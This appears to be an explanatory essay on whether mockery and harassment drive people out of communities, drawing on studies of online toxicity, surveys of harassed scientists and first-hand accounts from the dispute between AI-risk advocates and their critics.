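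*The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) covers 2,828 randomly selected open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers work on code together. A program designed for software discussions classified the comments, and 600 were checked by hand. People who had written toxic comments were more likely to receive them. Targets of abuse may therefore be more quarrelsome than other people to begin with, and quarrelsome people may leave a community sooner even if nobody abuses them. The same could be true of AI-risk advocates who enjoy fighting on X.

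The GitHub study found more toxicity in more popular projects, but it didn't measure who left. Comparing whole communities is therefore risky, because if popularity attracts hostility, the most hostile communities may also be the largest, even if the hostility drives some people away. Projects with corporate sponsors had less toxicity, and gaming projects had seven times as much as others, so a community's subject and management also seem to affect how toxic it is.

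Smirnov and colleagues have one good reply to doubts about causation, a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors in which people themselves blamed harassment for their absence. Among those who had witnessed harassment, 20% had stopped contributing for a while and 5% had stopped altogether. The survey was voluntary, and editors who had left for good were presumably hard to reach. Still, it is some evidence from a real community that hostility affects onlookers, as the laboratory experiments with mocking comedians suggested.

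### Rejection without an insult

Newcomers can also leave because regulars reject their work, even if nobody insults them. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) argued that the community had become too quick to reject newcomers while trying to protect the quality of its articles.

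The proportion of newcomers who were trying to help stayed fairly steady from 2006 onwards, which counts against the alternative explanation that newcomers had got worse. The researchers took random samples of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and had volunteers read their first edits without seeing the dates. The volunteers separated vandals and jokers from people who were at least trying to help.

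Even so, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had at least one early edit undone by other editors rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same period, the share still contributing at least two months after starting fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. In a statistical model, individual newcomers whose edits were rejected were also more likely to leave. But retention fell over the years even after accounting for rejection, so rejection was probably only part of the cause.

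Software made the treatment of newcomers more impersonal. When a newcomer tried to discuss an undone edit, editors who had undone it by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Editors who used Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time on average. Newcomers who received a message from another editor were more likely to stay, though this could partly be because people who stayed longer had more time to receive one. Shaw, Hill and a co-author later tested several of these explanations on hundreds of smaller wikis and reproduced some of the findings.

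None of this measures ridicule, since an editor can undo a change without being rude. But it suggests that a movement could lose many newcomers because its own members are curt with them, while it blames mockery from outsiders. A person who posts on an AI safety forum and gets only downvotes may decide it isn't for them without ever hearing of SneerClub.

### Scientists who warned the public

Surveys can provide some information about how people feel and whether they have stopped answering journalists' calls, which activity records can't show. Several have covered scientists who spoke about COVID-19 or climate change. Like AI-risk advocates, these scientists warn about dangers that part of their audience considers exaggerated.

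In 2021 the journal Nature sent a questionnaire to scientists who had discussed COVID-19 in the media. It recruited them through science media centres, which connect journalists with experts, in the United Kingdom, Canada, Taiwan, New Zealand and Germany. It also e-mailed researchers whom the press had quoted prominently in the United States and Brazil. Bianca Nogrady described the results in an article that Asia Research News republished. Of the 321 scientists who replied, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. More than 40% reported emotional or psychological distress after commenting in public.

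Scientists who faced frequent personal attacks were the most likely to report that the abuse had greatly affected their willingness to give interviews again. Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist in Liverpool, closed his Twitter account after people sent him pictures of coffins and hanged bodies. Yet 85% of respondents described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive, even if harassment followed. The rewards of public work evidently made up for the abuse for many of them.

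Global Witness, a campaign group, surveyed climate scientists with similar results. It e-mailed people on a contact list and used the polling company YouGov to collect their answers, according to its data note. Its *Global Hating* (2023) reports that 183 of 468 scientists (39%) had experienced online abuse or harassment over their climate work. PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023) adds that 51% of those 183 reported anxiety, 48% lost productivity and 21% depression.

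Of the scientists who had experienced abuse, 41% said they had become less likely to post about climate on social media, while 23% said they had become more likely to. These groups made up about 16% and 9% of everyone surveyed. Citing only the 41% would make the retreat from posting look far larger than it was.

Two British climate scientists who spoke to Fazackerley (2023) responded differently to online hostility. Mark Maslin, who gets a lot of abuse, intended to stay on Twitter and answer conspiracy theories with evidence. Doug McNeall had spent years debating climate sceptics, but had blocked or muted many accounts because the arguments were "definitely affecting my mental health". *Public backlash against science communicators* likewise reports that earlier studies found both self-censorship and stronger motivation to communicate. At an event described in Elephant in the Lab, a speaker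 said that severe attacks on scientists were rare and that many scientists had responded by becoming more active.

*Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists* (Peetz, Murray and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest international survey of this kind. The researchers collected e-mail addresses from papers in climate science, food and plant science, and astronomy, then analysed 2,086 replies. About 41% of respondents had experienced some form of intimidation in the previous five years. Of these, seven in ten felt at least some stress because of the most serious incident, and four in ten felt it often. *Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation*, a 2025 article about the same survey, reports that 34% of those affected had less desire to work in science and 35% collaborated less with colleagues.

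### Who answers and who is missing

How researchers recruit participants greatly affects the results. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* describes a 2022 survey in which the journal Science invited people who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had spoken to the media. Science found less than half the rate of attacks that Nature found.

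| Survey | Respondents | Share reporting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 (Scimex) | 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 | 81%, at least occasionally |
| Science, 2022 (Scimex) | 510 researchers who had published on COVID-19 | 38% |
| Global Witness, 2023 | 468 climate scientists | 39%, online |
| Peetz and colleagues, 2024 | 2,086 scientists in many fields | 41%, of any kind, over five years |

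Even the lower figures may be too high, because people who have been harassed are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about harassment. Science invited 9,585 researchers, and about 5% replied. If researchers who had faced an attack were three times as likely to reply as those who hadn't, a true rate of about 17% would be enough to produce the survey's 38%. The actual difference in reply rates is unknown. Peetz and colleagues had a response rate of only 2.9%, and they warn readers not to treat 41% as the rate for all scientists.

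Surveys that try to represent a whole profession give better estimates of how common harassment is. Elephant in the Lab mentions a representative study from 2022, presented by Atte Oksanen of Tampere University in Finland, in which 30% of researchers had experienced some form of harassment. Self-selection therefore may not have greatly inflated the other figures, although each study defined harassment differently.

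The surveys may underestimate how many people leave, since those who have left are the hardest to reach. In 2020, Peetz and colleagues sent invitations to addresses from papers published between 2012 and 2018, and received more than 20,000 automatic notices of failed delivery. Some of those addresses must have belonged to people who had changed careers, perhaps in some cases because of harassment. A survey can therefore miss the people whom attacks affected most, even if it exaggerates how many people face attacks.

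Many of the attackers were also students or colleagues rather than strangers on the internet. Times Higher Education's *Students most frequent perpetrators of academic staff harassment* (2024) describes a Swedish survey of almost 3,000 academics, four in ten of whom had experienced threats or harassment. Of those harassed or threatened in the past year, 49% blamed a student for the latest incident and only 14% blamed someone outside any university. In the survey by Peetz and colleagues, most intimidation in most fields came from inside the scientist's institution. Climate scientists were an exception, which makes them a better comparison for AI-risk advocates than academics in general.

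### Jokes and threats in the same total

Most of these surveys count a mocking reply and a death threat alike as abuse, so their averages reveal little about jokes.

Peetz and colleagues distinguished nine kinds of intimidation. Among scientists who named online abuse as their most serious incident, 26% often felt stressed because of it, the lowest share for any kind. The share was 40% for actual or threatened cuts to a budget or contract, and 55% for a broad category of other intimidating behaviour, mostly from people at work. The online figure is based on few people, since only about 5% of intimidated scientists named online abuse as their most serious incident. But it suggests that hostility from strangers online is usually easier to bear than hostility from a boss.

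Frequent stress was more common among scientists who had experienced more kinds of intimidation. It affected 26% of those who had experienced one kind, 42% of those who had experienced two and 60% of those who had experienced three or more. The pattern was similar within the broad category, which included ridicule, gossip, verbal abuse and exclusion from workplace activities. Of those who reported only one of these behaviours, 31% were often stressed, compared with 85% of the 72 people who reported at least five.

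The 31% figure combines ridicule with the other behaviours, so the effect of ridicule alone is unknown. People who experience many kinds of intimidation may also experience more severe forms of each. Even so, a person probably suffers much more when strangers mock them, complain to their employer and post their address online than when strangers only mock them. This supports the distinction between ridicule and harassment, but it also means a joke can do more damage to someone already under attack in other ways.

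The Wikipedia records suggest something similar. When Smirnov and colleagues raised the score at which a comment counted as toxic, the estimated loss of activity grew. They still found a significant loss at much lower thresholds, down to just above 0.3, where most people might not call a comment toxic. This doesn't establish that mild rudeness drives editors away, because every comment above the threshold counted, including slurs. A better test would compare comments scoring between, say, 0.3 and 0.5 with ordinary ones.

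Climate campaigners resemble many AI-risk advocates more than university scientists do, but the available survey of them mostly concerns severe abuse. The Ecologist's *Environmentalists targeted on social media* describes a Global Witness survey of more than 200 land and environmental defenders. According to Index on Censorship, 92% of them had experienced online abuse or harassment, including cyberattacks for 61% and doxxing (the publication of private details) for 58%. We can infer very little from these figures about people whose worst experience is a rude post about "doomers".

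### Women and minorities

Men and women both receive a lot of abuse, but of different kinds. Among climate scientists who had experienced abuse, 34% of women and 3% of men said that attackers targeted their sex or gender a great deal or a fair amount. Of these women, 13% had received threats of sexual violence. The gap was much smaller for threats of physical violence, which 19% of women and 16% of men had received. Nature's survey and a smaller Australian one found no clear difference between men and women in violent threats, which surprised Lyndal Byford, who worked on the Australian survey.

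Other sources do report a higher overall rate for women. VICE News reports that among climate scientists, women and people of colour were more likely to face online abuse. In the survey by Peetz and colleagues, women who reported harassment were more than four times as likely as men to report unwelcome sexual behaviour, and almost twice as likely to report other personal harassment. Much of this harassment happened at work and was unrelated to mockery by strangers.

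Evidence that women are more likely to withdraw comes mainly from studies that Smirnov and colleagues cite. One found that men and women were equally likely to face online abuse, but women faced more severe forms and were more likely to censor themselves to avoid it. In the 2015 survey of Wikipedia editors, women who had experienced toxicity were more likely than men to stop contributing. In another study, most of the women activists who had attended workshops on editing Wikipedia chose not to continue, mainly for safety reasons. These findings make it fairly likely that the same amount of hostility drives away a larger share of women than of men, though they don't give a ratio that would apply to AI safety.

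There is less evidence on race. Krutika Kuppalli, an infectious-diseases physician, received death threats after speaking about COVID-19, and abusers also told her that she "needs to go back where she came from". Theresa Tam, Canada's chief public-health officer, who is Asian Canadian, also faced racist abuse. Heidi Tworek, a historian who studies the abuse of health communicators, worries that such abuse will deter young researchers when the target is "somebody who is like you". This is plausible, but none of these surveys measured whether members of ethnic minorities withdrew more often.

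In AI safety, the effect of mockery probably depends heavily on its content. Jokes about the odds of extinction target a view that both men and women can hold, but replies to a woman's post about AI that remark on her body give her a reason to leave that her male colleagues don't have. Researchers who count both kinds of post equally could miss most of the harm to inclusiveness.

### Strangers, colleagues and employers

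A toxic comment on a Wikipedia talk page is addressed to one volunteer, usually about something the volunteer has just done, and comes from someone in the same project. Mockery of Yudkowsky mostly targets him, a famous man, and the people it might deter only witness it. The Wikipedia results therefore apply best to hostility inside the movement's own forums, or to cases in which someone with a large audience mocks an unknown person's post. They are weaker evidence about a student who scrolls past a joke about Yudkowsky and soon forgets it.

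Some evidence suggests that people keep quiet after watching others suffer. A few anonymous scientists in Nature's survey were hesitant to speak on certain topics for this reason. The UK Science Media Centre asked more than 20 scientists to join a briefing on the origins of the COVID-19 virus, and all of them declined. The centre says scientists feared attacks. In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, an interview study, a researcher recalled that colleagues had decided not to discuss forestry on Twitter because they only got negative responses. This last case is the closest to ordinary online hostility. In all of these cases, though, people avoided a topic or a platform but could continue their research, just as an AI safety researcher can leave X without leaving the field.

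The risk also rises with visibility. Among the climate scientists, 73% of those who appeared in the media at least once a month had experienced abuse, compared with 12% of those who never had. Mockery should therefore put more pressure on AI safety's spokespeople and campaigners than on researchers who rarely speak in public. The movement could keep most of its technical staff and still struggle to find people willing to go on television.

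Scientists can sometimes get help from an employer. Kuppalli's university gave her a parking space closer to her office and blocked e-mails from some of her regular abusers. But an Australian epidemiologist's university suggested that sexual abuse by e-mail was her own responsibility, until she compared it to someone shouting the same words in her lecture theatre. In Science's survey, fewer than one in ten harassed researchers received any given kind of support from their employers, such as legal or mental health help. An independent blogger or unpaid protester who warns about AI usually has no such employer, though a researcher at a large AI company does.

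Peetz and colleagues found that support at work was closely linked to whether people stayed. Among intimidated scientists who had turned to senior management, 4% to 5% left their jobs because of the incident if managers were supportive, and 18% to 22% if they weren't. These rates differed little between scientists who were often stressed and those who weren't. The groups were small, at 90 and 126 people, and anyone who quit in anger may remember their managers as less helpful than they were. Support from outside work was instead linked to leaving, with 13% of those who had a supportive friend outside work leaving, compared with 2% of those whose friend was unsupportive. The researchers think supportive friends may have helped people see that they had somewhere better to go. A scientist who moves to a better employer isn't lost to science, so counting resignations alone would overstate the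 damage.

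## First-hand accounts from those who were mocked and those who mocked

Researchers have surveyed climate scientists about abuse, but no known survey has covered AI-risk advocates' experiences of mockery. Some of the people involved have described it themselves, often publicly and at length. Their accounts can show that hostility hurt a particular person and how it felt, but not how common the harm is, because people who shrug off a joke rarely write essays about it, and people who decided to stay away from the movement have little reason to explain why on its forums.

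### A former admirer attacks Yudkowsky

The blogger omnizoid, an undergraduate, posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* on the EA Forum and LessWrong in August 2023. He had been a devoted reader. In his last year of school he built a debating case on Yudkowsky's view of quantum physics, and he later borrowed one of Yudkowsky's phrases for the title of a 44-part series on utilitarianism. Then he noticed that Yudkowsky sounded persuasive on subjects omnizoid knew nothing about but seemed wrong on almost every subject omnizoid knew.

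Omnizoid wanted readers to stop deferring to Yudkowsky, and argued against his views on consciousness, animals and decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose). He also thought those views did damage, and had heard people say Yudkowsky was their reason for not being vegan. Others expected to die before 40 because of Yudkowsky's predictions about AI, which omnizoid thought couldn't be good for their mental health. He complained that LessWrong jargon put ordinary people off effective altruism. Yet he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by warning about AI.

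The original version was much ruder than the one now online. In it omnizoid wrote that he had come to see Yudkowsky's work as "bullshit", accused his followers of spouting nonsense, and imitated his style with the stage direction "(condescending chuckle)". On 27 August he rewrote much of it. He admitted on the EA Forum that the tone had been "very unnecessarily hostile", but on LessWrong he said only that it was "not ideal". He kept the title, and he still calls the post a "hit piece" and says Yudkowsky "swindled" many clever people into believing implausible things.

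Yudkowsky answered the first points and then stopped. The main one concerned philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that match a person atom for atom but have no consciousness. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness can't be physical. Yudkowsky had written that this conclusion is normally called epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. But David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, had told him years earlier that a person can accept zombies without accepting epiphenomenalism. Yudkowsky replied to omnizoid that he knew philosophers didn't claim this openly, but he thought they were confused about their own thought experiment. A zombie talks about consciousness just as people do, he argued, so whatever it lacks can't be what makes people talk about it.

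He refused to discuss the rest in detail because the post had opened with personal attacks that it hadn't yet supported. He was "sad" that readers had upvoted it, and wondered whether the cause was fake accounts or "a downfall of EA". Omnizoid offered to bet at 19 to 1 that the moderators wouldn't find many newly created accounts.

The rudeness therefore gave Yudkowsky a reason not to answer, and omnizoid lost the chance of a reply to the section on animals, which one reader considered the best in the post. Yudkowsky might have ignored a polite version too, but he did engage with the argument about zombies, so he was willing to discuss at least some of the criticism.

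### What the readers said

Many commenters agreed with part of omnizoid's criticism of Yudkowsky but disliked how he made it. One, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, thought Yudkowsky was wildly overconfident about AI but considered his mistake about zombies quite subtle. Omnizoid conceded that he had exaggerated when he said no undergraduate would make it. The same commenter thought it unfair to belittle Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, since a professional philosopher who reviewed it for a journal had considered it potentially publishable after revisions, which is rare for people with no formal training. A LessWrong reader of *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* welcomed the specific objections but found the snark annoying, and added that Yudkowsky sometimes writes that way himself.

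Another commenter wrote that Yudkowsky "really does not deserve bashing, but rather kindness", and that readers forget "there is another person behind the screen". The same commenter thought that Yudkowsky skims expert texts, misrepresents debates in philosophy and is often plain wrong. Omnizoid answered that he had only said Yudkowsky was often wrong and hadn't attacked him as a person.

This exchange is weak evidence that mockery had harmed Yudkowsky. The commenter, a stranger, thought Yudkowsky was doing badly but blamed the approach of a danger he had warned about for years. In his reply, Yudkowsky expressed sadness about the forum's standards and did not mention his health.

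A different commenter accused omnizoid of trying to damage the reputation of Yudkowsky's essays, which many people in EA use to train themselves, as much as possible. The commenter also worried about recruitment, which was "already hard enough as is in the current ambiently-hostile environment". Omnizoid replied that he wanted people "to be more skeptical about Eliezer's views, not ruining his career or reputation". Both thought the other side was driving newcomers away, with the commenter blaming hostility and omnizoid blaming jargon. Neither gave an example of someone who had stayed away.

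One reader described being personally affected when another commenter blamed Yudkowsky for rationalists' indifference to animals. The reader wrote that such remarks made anyone who agreed with Yudkowsky feel that "my own agency and ability to think critically is being questioned" before the discussion had begun. The commenter apologised and set out each claim with its reasons, and the reader thanked them and had no strong objections to the new version. This suggests that criticism of Yudkowsky can feel like criticism of his readers, and that restating it with a little care can repair much of the damage.

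### A serious critic and ten years of mockery

The EA Forum's moderators objected to the insults and asked omnizoid to change the title. They also moved the post from the main section to "Personal Blog", saying its connection to doing good was unclear. Omnizoid accepted this, but other users argued that a community which often defers to Yudkowsky has an obvious interest in whether he is reliable, and that moderators should be especially careful when acting against criticism of a prominent figure.

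The moderator who had announced the move later called that part of the announcement "unambiguously bad" and put the post back. The move had probably done little more than add a small icon. But the moderator stood by the complaint about tone and didn't want people to think the forum would feature an inflammatory post just because its author had framed it as criticism.

A second moderator, who had pushed hardest for the move, admitted they had perhaps overreacted after seeing "people loving to hate on Yudkowsky for >10 years", including on a subreddit devoted to it. In hindsight, the moderator would have asked omnizoid to keep the good parts and cut the insults.

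If that is right, mockery by outsiders made it harder for an insider to get a fair hearing. Omnizoid shared many of the community's concerns and had written thousands of words of argument, but his tone was close enough to that of people who had sneered at the community for years that a moderator reacted to him as one of them. This harm differs from distress or lost recruits because it makes it harder for the movement to hear about its mistakes. It is only one case, and the moderator offered the explanation tentatively.

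The forum also corrected itself publicly within weeks, and its users were divided throughout. When a moderator first counted, 21 people had agreed with the decision and 18 had disagreed. After further discussion and omnizoid's changes to the post, 22 agreed and 23 disagreed. One user, disappointed by the moderators' delay in answering their critics, said they were less interested in the forum.

### Aaronson's sleepless nights

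Scott Aaronson has given the most detailed account of reading mockery of oneself. He found the forum SneerClub through a link on Scott Alexander's blog. He recalled that it depressed him about the world, but that he kept browsing "out of a fascination that I don't fully understand".

By early 2019 Aaronson had been spending hours every week on the Reddit forum SneerClub. In his account of giving it up, he says he would "toss and turn at night" wondering why two thousand people on Reddit hated him and what he could say to make them hate him less. He compared his visits to shooting up heroin. Even its members begged him to stop reading the forum.

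He traced the habit to childhood bullying. He thought part of his mind was obsessed with the idea that society hates people like him and went looking for proof, which he always found on SneerClub. A commenter had heard this way of thinking called "masochistic epistemology", in which whatever hurts must be true.

Several things helped Aaronson stop reading the forum. Friends had urged him to for some time. He had also noticed that its members found fault with everything done by people they disliked, so there was no point in trying to please them. Reading what the moderators and one of his most persistent attackers had posted elsewhere on Reddit finally changed his mind. The attacker had insulted the mathematician Michael Atiyah in a discussion commemorating him a few days after his death. Aaronson began to feel more pity than fear. He also gave some credit to an unnamed "reflecting-upon-one's-life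 aid" that was legal where he was but not yet in all fifty states. After a little over a month away, he called the change "a pure, unmitigated improvement to my quality of life".

That sequence is better evidence than a complaint alone, because Aaronson's distress accompanied the reading and lifted when he stopped. But he is the only witness, the period was short, and a person who has just broken a bad habit may feel unusually cheerful. His account also suggests that how much ridicule hurts depends heavily on the target's vulnerability. Unlike most people the forum mocked, he read it for hours a week, and he had feared bullies for decades before SneerClub existed.

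In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recounts that Aaronson gave a talk on AI safety at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2022, having just begun a year's leave to work on the subject at OpenAI. Mockery by a forum that laughs at worries about AI had cost him sleep but hadn't kept him out of the field, so his case doesn't fit the claim that ridicule deters people. However, he was already a well-known professor and could return to his university after the leave, so he was taking a smaller risk than a student would have been.

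### Why people joined SneerClub

The SneerClub readers who replied in the comments on Aaronson's post didn't sound like the bullies he described. One, who signed as "Sad anon", had loved Scott Alexander's blog and spent more than two years in the "Culture War" threads, which were political discussions on a Reddit forum for the blog's readers. Sad anon had gone there to argue calmly with white nationalists and felt that the calm side had lost. Its opponents were more numerous and had endless time, other liberals drifted away, and some of the replies were insulting. Sad anon came to find SneerClub "a cathartic break" from those arguments.

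Aaronson answered that he had looked through the threads himself and found appalling comments, but that as often as not someone had calmly argued against them. He thought few places on the internet still allowed that. Sad anon replied that they had been one of those arguing. Another commenter cited surveys in which most of the forum's users leaned left, and Sad anon objected that the most frequent commenters leaned right. Yet another commenter, who admired Aaronson's work, had joined SneerClub because its criticism of the threads seemed basically correct and dangerous to ignore.

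These two turned to sneering as a refuge from a community that had let them down, or as a way to support a complaint they thought important. Neither mentioned AI. If many members joined for similar reasons, some of the hostility toward AI-risk advocates began with an argument about racism, and better arguments about AI wouldn't have ended it. But these two volunteered their accounts on the blog of someone the group mocked, so they may be politer and more thoughtful than the average member.

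Other critics of the rationalists have hoped to affect events. In 2024, a worried LessWrong user claimed in a post that a major EA funder was avoiding projects that might damage the reputation of its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. After reading the post, one critic urged others to keep "sneering", saying it was working. Another critic said Moskovitz had attributed his objections to morality, which would make it less clear that the sneering had worked.

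An attempt to bring the two groups together went badly. Someone asked LessWrong's members what they would tell SneerClub's users to bridge the gap between their worldviews, and asked SneerClub the reverse. SneerClub removed its copy of the question. On LessWrong, one member said that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw excrement, and another replied that this was unfair to chimpanzees, who might learn sign language and explain. A SneerClub moderator then joined the thread and called everyone "obscenely delusional" for taking the joke in SneerClub's sidebar literally.

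The person who had asked the question said that comparing outsiders to chimpanzees was not the best way to be different from SneerClub. One member suggested, more usefully, that some sneerers enjoy bullying and aren't worth talking to, but that others have only picked up a distorted story from them and might listen to someone who spoke to them earnestly and directly. Sad anon would probably disagree that the story was distorted.

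### AI safety and AI ethics in 2023

Hostility between people who fear a future catastrophe and people who study AI's present harms grew more visible in 2023. That March, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and many people who worked on AI policy strongly criticised it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the specifics of the dispute matter less than the "nascent, identity-based conflict" it revealed between the two groups. Aaronson had seen the same hostility from inside OpenAI. In a talk quoted by Häggström, he said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

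The EA Forum member who had a distressing week on Twitter that summer thought that the hostility came almost entirely from the ethics side, and that it had grown since the public statement on extinction. The member was "quite upset and riled up", and later admitted they had somewhat lost their cool. They also acknowledged that they might have been looking out for attacks more than before.

The member wanted the movement to stop ignoring its critics. They argued that standing up to a bully in public might encourage others who privately agreed, and that a patient correction could reach onlookers even if the critic never changed their mind. The commenter who thought useful recruits would see through hostile pundits preferred to ignore the attacks, and said that doing so made it easier to stay busy and focused.

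Another commenter argued that correcting false claims about a movement makes people like it more only if its real views don't offend them, and some of those views might. For example, total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, could imply that people should accept a large risk of AI catastrophe for a small chance of creating huge numbers of happy digital minds. The commenter found criticism hardest to dismiss when it touched on such ideas, and reported feeling anxious about the whole subject. Part of that anxiety came from other effective altruists' beliefs rather than from mockery.

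They also disagreed about what counted as a smear. The distressed member thought a tweet by a prominent AI ethics researcher had called William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a eugenicist, and wondered whether a case like that could justify legal action. The other commenter thought that using the word without an explanation was misleading and unfair, but not libellous. MacAskill has written that a woman should wait a few weeks and have a different child if a child she conceived now would have terrible migraines. Most people would find this harmless, but some philosophers of disability regard it as bigoted, and it may fit certain definitions of eugenics.

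Others on the safety side thought their own community shared the blame. In *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, King urged "understanding and kindness" towards critics who used the label TESCREAL. He e-mailed Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender to praise their research and say he was "saddened by those in my community who have treated you harshly". He noted that many of these critics had voiced fears for their physical safety, and that such fears can lead to depression and post-traumatic stress.

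So the hostility went both ways, and each side may have seen mainly what was aimed at it. King also invited his readers to send similar messages to the critics. He meant well, but a person who already feels unsafe might not enjoy hearing from dozens of strangers in the community she fears, even friendly ones.

The distressed member, known on the forum as JWS, stayed. That December, JWS (2023) handed out light-hearted awards for good posts because many people found the EA Forum "anxiety inducing" on account of all the criticism among members. A year later, JWS wrote that X was no place for an effective altruist, with attacks from all directions, and felt less attached to EA than they had for a long time.

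JWS may have drifted away because of the attacks, a quarrel within effective altruism, or both. In 2024 JWS complained that effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area, who cared almost exclusively about AI safety, held too much of the community's money and power. JWS also described widespread distrust of them among people at a London conference. JWS has written about their feelings for years but may not know whether the attacks or the quarrel mattered more.

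### The accusations involving Émile Torres

The most serious accusations concern Émile Torres, who was once more involved in effective altruism and became one of its harshest critics. An anonymous writer using the name Mark Fuentes published *Émile P. Torres’s history of dishonesty and harassment*, which alleges that Torres grossly distorted facts, persistently harassed people and created fake identities. Torres denies harassing anyone, and in *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous* calls several of the claims demonstrably false. They say Fuentes's article relies on people with easily found records of racism, sexism and trolling, and cites drafts that Torres briefly posted for colleagues to comment on and then decided not to publish.

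Torres in turn accuses the effective altruist community of two years of harassment, defamation and threats of violence against its critics. The anonymous writer added a note to *Émile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment* condemning threats "in the strongest terms possible". The writer denied ever contacting Torres and claimed not to know who ran the accounts that Torres said had sent threats.

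Anonymity makes both sides' claims hard to check. Readers can't judge the motives or record of an accuser who won't give a name, although someone who fears harassment has a good reason not to give one. They also can't tell whether an anonymous threat came from an effective altruist, a troll who enjoys other people's feuds, or someone else. Torres may well have received frightening messages even if no one in the movement wrote them, and the allegations against Torres could be partly true.

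People took sides despite the uncertainty. In *Phil Torres' article*, a 2021 EA Forum discussion whose title uses the name Torres then published under, a commenter explained why they didn't believe an earlier claim that effective altruists had intimidated and silenced critics. They thought Torres had distorted the truth before, citing Torres's use of a passage by Olle Häggström to discredit longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. According to the commenter, Torres knew that Häggström broadly supports longtermism and had written the passage to warn about how not to apply it. The commenter added that they probably wouldn't have investigated even without this example, partly because it seemed "super unlikely" that people they knew would intimidate anyone.

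It is reasonable to distrust Torres if Torres has misled people. The second reason is weaker, because people who harass strangers can be pleasant to their friends. A movement that reasoned this way could miss real threats against its critics, and members with doubts might conclude that nobody would believe them either.

The anonymous allegations also had an effect. One EA Forum commenter had thought Torres's false statements came from motivated reasoning, not conscious lying, but became a little less sure after being reminded of the claim about fake identities. Another, in the comments on *Émile P. Torres’s history of dishonesty and harassment*, argued that effective altruists could have ignored a random person on X but not someone quoted in major newspapers and magazines, because readers take that as a sign of honesty. That is a fair argument for answering Torres's claims about the movement,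 but it is much less clear that the answer should include anonymous charges about Torres's conduct.

### People who regretted their hostility

A few of the movement's attackers have changed their behaviour but kept most of their opinions. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, a LessWrong discussion, a long-time critic deleted a page of embarrassing Yudkowsky quotations to show that his offer of peace was sincere. Someone on the other side described the critic's earlier work as an uneven mix of fairly reasonable criticism, deliberate distortion and character assassination, such as digging up things Yudkowsky wrote at 16. That person had hesitated to say this, fearing that the critic would feel misrepresented and have to defend himself again.

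The fullest account comes from the economist Glen Weyl, co-author of *Radical Markets*. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) admitted that for months he had singled out the rationalists with hostile articles and "snide comments" on Twitter, while treating religious fundamentalists and ethno-nationalists, with whom he also disagreed deeply, less harshly. He had told himself that Silicon Valley was the greatest unaccountable concentration of power in the world and that the rationalists embodied it.

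Weyl came to think that this was confused, because rationalists gather around blogs and meet-ups, while the technology industry runs on companies and investors, and most people in it care far less about ideas. He also decided that guilt and shame had driven him, mainly because he recognised in the rationalists a way of thinking he was embarrassed to have shared. Sad anon and omnizoid had been admirers too. Three cases are weak evidence, but some of the fiercest mockery of a movement may come from people who once felt close to it and know its weak points.

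Weyl did not take back his criticism. His distaste for most rationalist writing had "only grown", and he still thought many of the arguments in the articles he had shared were reasonable. He regretted the disproportion, along with hints of conspiracy that he now called "basically hateful". He also thought the rationalists, who worried about the dangers of technology, could have been allies in limiting the race to invest in AI, and that unbalanced attacks made such an alliance harder.

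Weyl called the essay "more a confession and warning than an apology", and some rationalists weren't impressed. A LessWrong reader thought he was admitting an embarrassing strategic error to his own side while offering nothing to the people they had attacked. Someone else summarized the essay as saying that the rationalists were even worse than Weyl had thought, but being mean is bad. Weyl replied that he had never called it an apology.

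## Other causes of distress and exclusion inside the movement

People inside the movement, as well as outsiders, make AI-risk advocates feel stupid. Yudkowsky does this, and his regular targets include effective altruists. If members suffer or leave mainly because of how other members treat them, blaming outside mockery will lead the movement to address the wrong problem.

### Yudkowsky's own put-downs

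In late 2025, a LessWrong member was deciding whether to support MIRI's fundraiser for its public communications. The member loved Yudkowsky's writing but couldn't see what he gained by insulting people in public. As the member remembered it, Yudkowsky had said in an EA Forum comment that effective altruists who started to expect advanced AI soon only after ChatGPT appeared had the intelligence of a houseplant. The member was also worried because people's opinion of Yudkowsky affected whether they were willing to read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when the member recommended it.

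Yudkowsky replied that he had been misquoted. Somebody had asked whether people deserved credit for predicting, as late as 2025, that advanced AI would arrive within 30 years, and he had answered that doing so only showed more intelligence than a potted plant. He told the member to ask a language model to explain the difference. The member apologised for the misquotation but found that advice insulting too.

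Yudkowsky wrote of his general tone that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working". He admitted that rudeness might not work either, but said it takes less time. He added that he was tired and would stop talking if he had to be polite. The main plan, he said, was for other people to address the audiences he might put off. When someone urged him to learn to be less abrasive, he said he had tried when he was younger and didn't expect better results "on the 13th try".

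It is hard to tell whether rudeness has worked any better. One supporter thought more people had engaged with the danger of extinction since Yudkowsky changed his tone. But AI also improved enormously over those years, which would have frightened many people however he spoke. The member who began the discussion cited Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down AI development as an example of tact, so his put-downs may have contributed little to one of his most widely read warnings.

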